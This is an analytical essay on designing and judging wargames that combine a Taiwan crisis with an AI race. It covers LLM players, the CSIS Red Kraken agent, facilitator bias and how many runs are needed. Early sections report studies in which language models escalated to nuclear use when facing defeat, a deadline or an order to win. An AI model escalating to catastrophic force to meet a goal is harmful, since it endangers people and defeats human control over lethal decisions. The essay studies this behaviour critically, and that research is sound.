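The games had no human players for comparison. Deadlines also strongly affected the results. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75 percent of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100 percent to 33 percent. Payne also writes that one model seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline. This is a problem for using an AI system to play China in an AI race, because "The United States will reach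 AGI in nine months" is a deadline. An attack on Taiwan might reflect how the model handles deadlines in general.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got much calmer results at first. Their AI players controlled two nuclear powers with a border dispute, set their own goals and could make any move. They avoided war, even after the organizers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the organizers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

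Other specialists blame the training data, which contains a lot of writing about deterrence and coercion and much less about how crises end peacefully. League and Dawson suspect the game's objectives. They admit that a few runs of each version can't settle the question, and that their game differed from Payne's in its goals and in letting players invent their own moves. Both explanations could be true if a model draws on the writing about deterrence and coercion mainly when someone tells it to win.

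Small changes in the setup can greatly affect how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of an earlier wargame in which one model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before each move cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 percent. They tested only one small model, but they chose it because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

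Newer models remain sensitive to wording. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight in a dispute over Greenland, and all of them escalated more after a prompt that emphasized coercion. The study counts harsh language and economic pressure as escalation, so the result isn't comparable with Payne's nuclear strikes. The Chinese models also behaved differently from the Western ones. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English and asks whether other languages carry associations that strengthen restraint. A designer who wants an AI system to play Beijing should therefore try at least one Chinese model, and prompts in both Chinese and English.

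| Study | Models | Date of the models | How they chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Institute | GPT-4 | 2023 | Wrote recommendations | More cautious than people |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 to 2024 | Picked from a list after a simulated discussion | Sometimes more aggressive than people |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral 7B | 2024 | Picked from 27 actions | Escalation fell by about half with simple changes |
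| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | Picked from 30 actions | Nuclear use in 95 percent of games |
| *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and six others | Mostly 2026 | Picked from set actions | All escalated more after a coercive prompt |

The table can't show whether models have become calmer or more aggressive over time, because the games changed along with the models. None of these models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so the numbers are probably out of date, but the finding that the setup affects the result is more likely to remain true.

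AI players are still attractive for a combined exercise because they make it possible to run hundreds of games. An essay in War on the Rocks objects that wargames produce "human data", since players bring their own careers, cultures and attitudes to risk. This seems right if the aim is to learn what officials would do. AI players are more useful for finding loopholes in the rules and choosing which conditions to test with human players. If AI teams playing China invade more often when they are behind in the AI race, the organizers should check whether this also happens with other models and prompts before spending money on a human game.

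### An AI system that plays China

On July 21, 2026, a bipartisan group from two House committees played the role of the US government in a game against Red Kraken, an AI agent that CSIS had built to play Beijing. The scenario begins in summer 2027. China is holding its largest exercise yet around Taiwan, which amounts to a quarantine, and US intelligence has detected preparations for cyberattacks on American transport. Beijing wants to delay the deployment of US forces and put domestic political pressure on the US administration.

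Each side divides a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five are traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involve information and AI, such as misinformation and logistics software. A side wins a target if it has at least three more tokens there than its opponent. CSIS describes three moves:

1. The US team spread its defenses across both kinds of target. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and planes kept running.
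2. The US team protected the main transport hubs but left some commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again and added the companies and software that connect shippers with the military.
3. The US team continued to defend many targets. Red Kraken turned to undefended logistics software and corrupted the data that people use to plan shipments.

CSIS concludes that an adaptive agent made the game more realistic and that the exercise showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The claim about adaptation is reasonable, because the members of Congress made choices that had consequences. A scripted inject would have hit the same targets whatever they defended.

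The claim about Beijing is much harder to support. CSIS trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine, more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations and studies of cyber strategy. This is a sensible collection, but it includes only operations that someone discovered and attributed to China, and none of them took place during a war with the United States. Because the training data also included CSIS's own studies, the agent's behavior can't independently confirm CSIS's ideas about how China would use cyberattacks.

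The rules may explain much of what the agent did. Suppose each side has 20 tokens, and the US team puts two on each of the ten targets. The attacker needs five tokens to win a target, so it can win four of them if it knows how the US team placed its tokens. If the US team leaves a target empty, the attacker needs only three tokens to win it. Any competent player would therefore look for empty targets, with or without Chinese doctrine. CSIS could check this by having an untrained model and a few human China specialists play against the same American defenses.

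One session also can't show how stable the agent's choices are. Red Kraken might have attacked railways if the organizers had rerun the first move. Reconvening the members of Congress would be hard, but CSIS could easily replay their recorded defenses against the agent a hundred times. CSIS could also train a version of the agent only on operations before a certain date and test whether it predicts the targets of later operations better than a general-purpose model does.

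CSIS wants Congress to go further and test draft laws against such agents. An agent could help find gaps in a bill, since a gap is worth fixing whoever exploits it. But ranking the gaps by how likely China is to exploit them would require evidence that the agent resembles China, which a single session doesn't provide.

### AI in the crisis and AI development during it

These games provide some evidence about how AI affects decisions in a crisis. People tend to want a human to approve lethal force, AI advisers can suggest useful options that people miss, and an AI adversary can exploit a weak defense. The games provide almost no evidence about how a Taiwan crisis would change AI development, because their AI systems don't change during play.

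In the Hoover game, players plan one week ahead, which is too short for a chip shortage to matter. Red Kraken doesn't get weaker if China loses access to chips. George Mason's exercise came closest to covering supply disruption when China stopped $145 billion of electronics exports to the United States. The human council responded with sanctions, and GPT-4 proposed looking for other markets and increasing production. Neither the council nor GPT-4 had to decide which AI companies would go without equipment.

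The game also leaves out the attention channel, in which a Taiwan crisis distracts officials from AI policy, for a similar reason. CSIS points out that trouble at a few ports can take up senior officials' time while they try to work out what Beijing intends, but the members of Congress in the game had no AI treaty or safety test to be distracted from.

Using AI in war could still affect the reasons for fighting. The nuclear policy expert James Acton told Keating that if the United States were much better at integrating AI, it might win a war over Taiwan so quickly that China would feel pressure to use nuclear weapons immediately. A designer could test this by giving the American side a much better AI defense system in half of the runs. The comparison would show how an AI lead affects a war that has already started, but not whether the race to gain that lead causes the war.

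To connect the two subjects, the players' decisions about AI development should determine which system they have in the crisis. Suppose a team that takes time to test its naval defense system gets one that is 97 percent accurate, and a team that rushes gets one that is 78 percent accurate. If the system has to classify 20 boats and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is:

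- Tested system: 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46 percent
- Rushed system: 1 − 0.78²⁰ ≈ 99 percent

Not every mistake would kill someone, so the facilitator would need another roll to decide whether this one did. The accident would then depend on what the team did in the AI race instead of on the script. If the accident leads to a blockade, the loss of chips can delay the improved system the team planned to build next.

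## Choosing players and rules, and judging what the runs show

A report on a combined exercise might state that China blockaded Taiwan after falling behind in AI. The China team may have chosen the blockade after deliberating, but it's also possible that the players arrived expecting one, the scoring rewarded it, or the facilitator announced it to keep the game moving. A careful reader can often tell these cases apart, and a designer can prevent some of the problems before the first run.

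Even a fair game shows only what a few groups did on a few afternoons. How much that proves depends on how many times the game is run and what the organizers can compare those runs with.

### Who plays

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the players of Intelligence Rising came largely from AI circles. Such players have often read the same arguments about races and dangerous systems, and may act them out. One sign of this is a player in the role of defense minister who explains a move in AI safety terms. Researchers could check for this effect by giving the same scenario to officials who work on Taiwan and seeing whether they make the same moves.

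Westerners usually play the Chinese leaders. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out that getting an American general to spend a day at a think tank is hard, and recruiting Chinese citizens with government connections is much harder. Specialists on China are a reasonable substitute, but they disagree. In the Syracuse game, described in War on the Rocks, some players thought Beijing had to act within this decade, while the military balance favored it. Others linked the timing to Xi Jinping's age, and still others thought China would gain by waiting.

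A single China team commits to one of these views with its first move, often without noticing. A designer could instead write each view into a separate briefing and assign the briefings to China teams at random. If teams that fall behind in AI use force under all three briefings, the result doesn't depend much on a guess about Beijing's timetable. If only the "this decade" teams do, the designers should report that the result depends on that briefing.

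The Syracuse organizers also complain that most games portray the Chinese military as operating at peak efficiency, although it hasn't fought a major conflict since 1979. A facilitator could give the China team some reports from its own forces that turn out to be wrong.

Taiwan often gets even less attention than China. Vermilion China's *Struggling Through the Problem Set* notes that the Syracuse game seems to have had no one from Taiwan and argues that most wargames don't portray the island realistically. This is a bigger problem in a combined exercise, where someone has to decide what happens to the chip plants.

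Senior players aren't necessarily better than junior ones. Reddie (2024), a political scientist who designs wargames, lists the difference between "elite" and "non-elite" play as an open question. If a designer can recruit 12 officials and 200 students, it probably makes sense to run the game many times with students and a few times with officials, to see whether the two groups behave differently.

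### What the scenario and scoring decide in advance

Most Taiwan games take today's world and add a crisis. Heath thinks this builds a contradiction into the game. China and the United States are at peace for many reasons, including trade and nuclear weapons, and those reasons still apply during the crisis. The players have to fight a war their countries have little motive to fight. If they keep asking why they are fighting, or the facilitator talks them out of a settlement they reached in the first hour, the scenario probably has this fault.

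Heath would model the background on countries that went to war after years of hostility, with several disputes at once and allies who join in. That would make the war more believable but the motive channel harder to study, because if every historical model is a rivalry that ended in war, the China team may fight whatever the state of the AI race. It would be safer to play two backgrounds, one like today and one much more hostile, and see whether falling behind in AI changes China's decisions in either.

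Sometimes a game's finding is already built into its scenario. The Schar Strategic Gaming Project's *Crisis Simulation* describes a 2026 game at George Mason University, mainly a teaching exercise for graduate students. The organizers designed it to begin with a quarantine of Taiwan and escalate to a direct attack. They then drew a lesson about escalation, reporting that uncertainty made the American and Japanese teams cautious, that the China team took this caution for weakness, and that its provocations led to more fighting than it wanted.

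This may be a fair account of what happened between the teams, but the game can't show that uncertainty caused the escalation. The scenario was going to escalate anyway, and no other group played it with clear alliance commitments. A reader can spot this fault by comparing a report's scenario description with its findings, and an event that appears in both deserves very little weight.

Scoring can have the same effect. A team in Intelligence Rising can win by keeping a three-point lead in one kind of power, which gives players a reason to race that a real government might not have. The company roles also push their players to race, so racing between companies in a run is partly a result of the rules. When players know which turn is last, they can attack late with almost no consequences, so a reader should check whether attacks cluster near the end.

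Organizers could drop the victory conditions and let each team explain afterwards what it achieved. They could also end the game at random, for example by having the facilitator roll a die after every turn from the fourth onward and stop on a 1 or 2. The game would then reach a seventh turn about 30 percent of the time ((2/3)³), and no team could save an attack for a last turn when others have no time to retaliate. But everyone would have to keep the whole day open.

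The amount of detail in a game may also affect how readily players escalate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by John Emery, who has studied early RAND games, that very abstract, computer-assisted wargames produce more escalation because they hide the human and ethical consequences. If Emery is right, players will find it easier to order a blockade when they are told that it lowers "global stability" by two points than when they are told that it leaves hospitals without power. Organizers could test this by giving half the groups only the points and the other half the points plus reports from the hospitals.

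### Who makes the rulings and keeps the records

Three facilitators helped build Intelligence Rising, ran its games and wrote the paper about them. Because the same people decided how moves turned out, remembered what happened and judged what it meant, a mistaken belief about AI races could go uncorrected at all three steps. The problem doesn't make their conclusions wrong, and they acknowledge it.

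The problem is common in wargaming. Tecott (2022) warns in *Article Review 157* that adjudicators often work under time pressure, out of sight and with teaching or research goals of their own. They sometimes push a game where they want it to go without admitting to the "thumb on the scale". Goldblum and Reddie (2023) write in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* that, in the worst case, the organizers' rulings could steer a game toward a result its sponsor wanted from the start.

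Facilitators of a combined exercise will have to improvise some rulings, because nobody can write a rule for every deal that an AI company might offer Taiwan's government. Elizabeth Bartels argues in War on the Rocks that sticking rigidly to the original design can slow a game down and spoil its data. She wants designers to explain each change and its effect on the findings, in most cases to the players as well as the analysts. Facilitators could log the move, the ruling, the reason and the main alternative. Without a log, a report may state that a blockade "slowed AI progress by a year" when the facilitator improvised that figure during the game.

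The organizers can also check how much the results depend on the facilitator. They take 20 moves from the log, remove the results and ask a second facilitator to rule on whether each move succeeds or fails. If the two facilitators agree on 12 moves, when coin flips would agree on about 10, the results of this game depend mostly on who ran it. Prepared tables should improve the agreement. Tecott similarly recommends using military models to inform adjudicators' rulings on combat.

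Missing records are harder to repair. The facilitators filled in report forms for only 17 of their 43 games. Suppose that 5 of the 17 had included an attack on Taiwan:

- Recorded games: 5 / 17 ≈ 29 percent
- All games, if none of the other 26 included an attack: 5 / 43 ≈ 12 percent
- All games, if all of the other 26 did: 31 / 43 ≈ 72 percent

The truth would probably be near the middle, but people remember dramatic games better than dull ones and may be more willing to write them up. Somebody other than the facilitator should complete the form on the day of the game, even if little happened.

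### Whether wargames are evidence

Designers usually reply that games explore the future rather than predict it. Bae (2020), in *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?*, argues that a good game prepares people for an uncertain future even if it can't foresee it. Ellison and Shepherd, in *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?*, treat wargames as immersive thought experiments, which don't depend on repeated runs.

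CNA's *Wargame for Better Solutions, Not Better Wargames* (2021) argues that the officers who request games have a badly defined problem, want recommendations they can use right away, and are rarely interested in perfect methods.

This defense works for a report that identifies a previously overlooked problem, because one run is enough to reveal one. If a US team discovers that it has no way to contact Beijing about an AI accident during a blockade, that gap is real even if the players were unusual. Officials who took part also know which rulings seemed strange and can give less weight to the results that depended on them.

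The defense is much weaker when the report recommends a policy. A recommendation to relax chip controls because a China team that is behind in AI attacks sooner depends on a prediction about what China would do under different controls. Rubel (2006) argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that predictive value is critical because most war games are about the future in some way, while acknowledging that many veteran gamers will protest.

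Academics have had the same argument. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue that games resemble real decisions more closely than surveys do, because players become immersed, deal with each other and face the consequences. But they advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction. Tecott finds this odd, since understanding what causes a behavior should make it easier to predict, at least probabilistically. That seems right. Tecott also doubts that being more realistic than a survey is enough, because it is a big assumption that players behave as leaders would when the real decision could destroy cities.

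There is some direct evidence on whether play predicts decisions. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, compared three ways of forecasting eight conflicts:

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students using their own judgment | 357 | 32% |
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students playing the parties to the conflict | 105 | 62% |

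The role-players were right about twice as often as the experts. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) reviewed an earlier round of this research, in which game theorists did no better than chance. Armstrong thought the study's biases favored game theory, so role play's real advantage was probably larger.

This is encouraging, especially for designers who can only get students. But the 105 forecasts covered only eight conflicts, and groups that played the same conflict had the same briefing, so the forecasts are closer to eight pieces of evidence than to 105. *Role Play Works* reports that forecasters in the earlier research picked the most likely decision from a list. A Taiwan game has no such list unless the designer writes one, and a list that omits "wait five years" rules out a plausible answer. An error rate of 38 percent is also high when the question is whether to expect a war.

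Both sides can cite good stories from history. ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) argues for wargaming AI by pointing to American naval officers who gamed carrier operations between the world wars, and credits those games with part of the victory at Midway. Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) recounts how senior American officers used role play to test plans for bombing North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail and that any bombing would be worse than none, but the president still chose limited bombing, which failed.

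Both stories are about games that turned out to be right, and people tell such stories more often than stories about games that were wrong. A fair test would take every game from some period, including the forgotten ones, and count how many were right.

Goldblum and Reddie propose a different way to make games more convincing: running them as experiments. Organizers randomly assign players to a version with the factor under study or one without it, and run each version many times. Their own example is SIGNAL, a game about nuclear crises with online, board game and tabletop exercise versions. Cards determine which weapons each player has, so the researchers could add low-yield nuclear weapons without changing anything else. They found some support for the theory that such weapons make nuclear use more likely.

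But an experiment has to be simple enough to repeat, which Goldblum and Reddie admit can reduce realism and the players' freedom. Bartels is more skeptical about measurement in general, and suggests that anyone who needs a numerical answer should look for another method. That seems too strict when the aim is to compare two versions of a game. The results can't establish the chance of a Chinese invasion, but they might show that players invade much more often in one version than in the other, and the record of their discussions may show why.

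### What a few runs can prove

Suppose that 5 of 15 games include a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The observed rate is 33 percent, with a usual 95 percent interval of about 12 to 62 percent. If the true rate for games like these were 12 percent, about one in 40 sets of 15 games would include five or more attacks, and if it were 62 percent, about one in 40 would include five or fewer. The result is therefore compatible with attacks being either fairly rare or the normal outcome.

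A run of games without an attack proves surprisingly little too. If the true rate is 40 percent, the chance that six games in a row include no attack is:

0.6⁶ ≈ 5 percent

The rate could still be nearly 40 percent after six peaceful games. Bringing that upper limit below 10 percent would take 29 peaceful games.

These calculations use the number of runs, not the number of people, because members of a team reach each decision together. The Hoover Institution's naval game had 214 participants but only 48 teams.

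They also assume that the runs are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose that three facilitators run five games each, and each has a personal style that makes their games resemble each other. Statisticians measure this resemblance on a scale from 0 to 1. With a value of 0.3, the 15 runs are worth only:

15 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 7 independent runs

Two attacks in seven games would give an interval of 4 to 71 percent for the chance of an attack. The games are even less independent if players have heard how an earlier one ended. No formula can correct for a rule that every run shares, and a thousand runs would only give a very precise estimate of its effect.

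The results of the CSIS invasion game aren't probabilities either, because Cancian and colleagues chose how often to play each scenario. China was clearly defeated in 8 of the 24 runs, or 33 percent, but 18 of those runs used pessimistic assumptions and only 3 used the base scenario. If CSIS had swapped those numbers and each scenario had kept its own rate of defeats, the total would be:

- Base scenario: 18 × 2/3 = 12
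- Pessimistic: 3 × 4/18 ≈ 0.7
- Optimistic: 2
- Taiwan alone: 0

That is about 14.7 of 24, or 61 percent. The share nearly doubles although nothing about the war has changed.

When Military Times reported on the game, the United States was heavily involved in 21 of 22 runs, but that likewise doesn't mean it has a 95 percent chance of fighting for Taiwan. To get a probability of defeat, someone would have to weight the results by how likely each scenario is, and the game provides no evidence for those weights. Heginbotham (2023), in *Why We Believe the U.S. Still Has the Upper Hand*, properly states the finding with its conditions, which are that China would lose if the United States keeps investing in deterrence and intervenes directly and vigorously.

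### A design that tests the link

Crisis coupling is a claim about differences, so testing it takes at least three versions of the same game:

| Version | AI race | Taiwan crisis |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | Yes | No |
| Taiwan only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the "both" runs with the "AI only" runs shows how a Taiwan crisis affects AI development, and comparing them with the "Taiwan only" runs shows how an AI race affects the crisis.

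The versions that leave out one of the subjects need something in its place. If the "AI only" teams have less to do, the comparison will show only that people with two problems spend less time on each. These teams could be given an equally demanding crisis unrelated to China or chips, such as a hurricane and a run on the banks. In the "Taiwan only" version, the AI companies would still exist, but their systems would stay at their first-turn level and nobody would expect AGI.

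In both versions with a Taiwan crisis, an inject in the first turn has the Chinese coast guard begin inspecting ships. The China team can then call off the inspections, continue them, or move to a blockade or an attack. Because the inject starts the crisis, the game can't show whether an AI race would start one.

Chance decides which players get which version, and every facilitator runs each version equally often, so that one facilitator's habits don't look like an effect of the crisis. The person who scores the records should know as little as possible about which version produced them. The organizers also need to choose a main measure for each channel before the first run:

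| Channel | Versions to compare | Main measure | Also worth recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Both and AI only | Compute that the leading AI developers have at the end | Who gives up chips, and who decides |
| Motive | Both and Taiwan only | Whether China blockades or attacks Taiwan | The turn, the target and the reason the team wrote down beforehand |
| Attention | Both and AI only | Tasks completed from a prepared list on AI safety | AI messages to Beijing, and agreements that someone secretly breaks |

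The supply measure depends heavily on the chip model, so the useful result is how players use the chips that remain. Choosing the measures in advance matters because a game produces many things to count. If the organizers test 20 unrelated measures and the crisis affects none of them, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that China uses force in 30 percent of "Taiwan only" games and the AI race raises this to 60 percent. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, and want an 80 percent chance of finding one that is. For those settings, the standard formula uses the values 1.96 and 0.84:

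(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

Each version therefore needs about 40 runs, and stricter tests call for closer to 50. Smaller effects take many more:

| Rate of force rises from 30% to | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 40% | About 350 |
| 50% | About 90 |
| 60% | About 40 |
| 80% | About 12 |

The last figure is somewhat optimistic because the formula is less accurate for small groups.

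Even 10 runs of each version, which many organizers would be pleased to manage, may be too few to show whether an AI race affects China's use of force. Suppose China uses force in 3 of 10 games without a race and 6 of 10 with one. If the race had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 37 percent of the time.

Three versions with 40 runs each make 120 runs. Intelligence Rising's facilitators ran 43 games in just under four years, so at their pace 120 runs would take more than ten years. With 13 players and four hours per run, they would take 6,240 player hours, more than four times what RAND counted for its first 52 sessions. But RAND has since run hundreds of two-hour simulations, so 120 runs are realistic for an organization that keeps each run short.

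A better measure can save a lot of work. Whether China attacked is a yes or no, which carries little information. A count of completed tasks carries more. In the example of the port attack, groups without a blockade completed five of six AI tasks on average and the others completed three. If the typical spread between groups is 1.5 tasks, the formula for averages gives:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 / 2)² ≈ 9

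About 10 runs per version would then be enough for the attention channel. Only the motive comparison needs 40 runs per version, so the "AI only" version could have just 10, and the total would fall from 120 to 90. The assumed spread is a guess, and a few trial runs would show whether it is reasonable.

Bartels recommends treating games as part of a cycle of research in which researchers use each study to choose the next, so it would be a mistake to start with the 90 runs. Three or four long games with experienced players could first show whether anyone connects the AI race to Taiwan at all, and what they say when they do. The short version can then test the most interesting connection. If the effect appears, the organizers can ask another team to repeat the experiment with different facilitators and a different rulebook. They would learn more from that than from another 40 runs of their own.

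### A checklist for reading a report

*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), the report of a working group of practitioners, sets some minimum conditions for a valid game. The objectives should suit a game and drive its design, the organizers should run it as designed, and the reporting should be honest and complete. For an exercise on Taiwan and AI, a reader can ask:

- **Who chose the important event?** An attack that a China team chose is evidence about those players. One that the organizers announced is part of the scenario.
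- **Could China have done nothing?** If not, the game has no evidence on why China would use force.
- **Who played China and Taiwan?** "Experts" is too vague, and an empty chair means that the facilitator decided.
- **Which rule or ruling produced the result?** A reader who can't find it should treat the result as the facilitator's opinion.
- **Which subject did the game reduce to a single event?** Its findings about that subject are mostly assumptions.
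- **How many times did people play the same version?** Runs with different assumptions don't add up to a probability.
- **What happened in the games without the crisis, or without the AI race?** If there weren't any, the report can suggest a cause but can't show one.
- **Does the report account for every run?** Missing games could change the result more than any other item on this list.
- **Would the sponsor have published the opposite result?** If that seems unlikely, the reader should look for the rules and try changing one.
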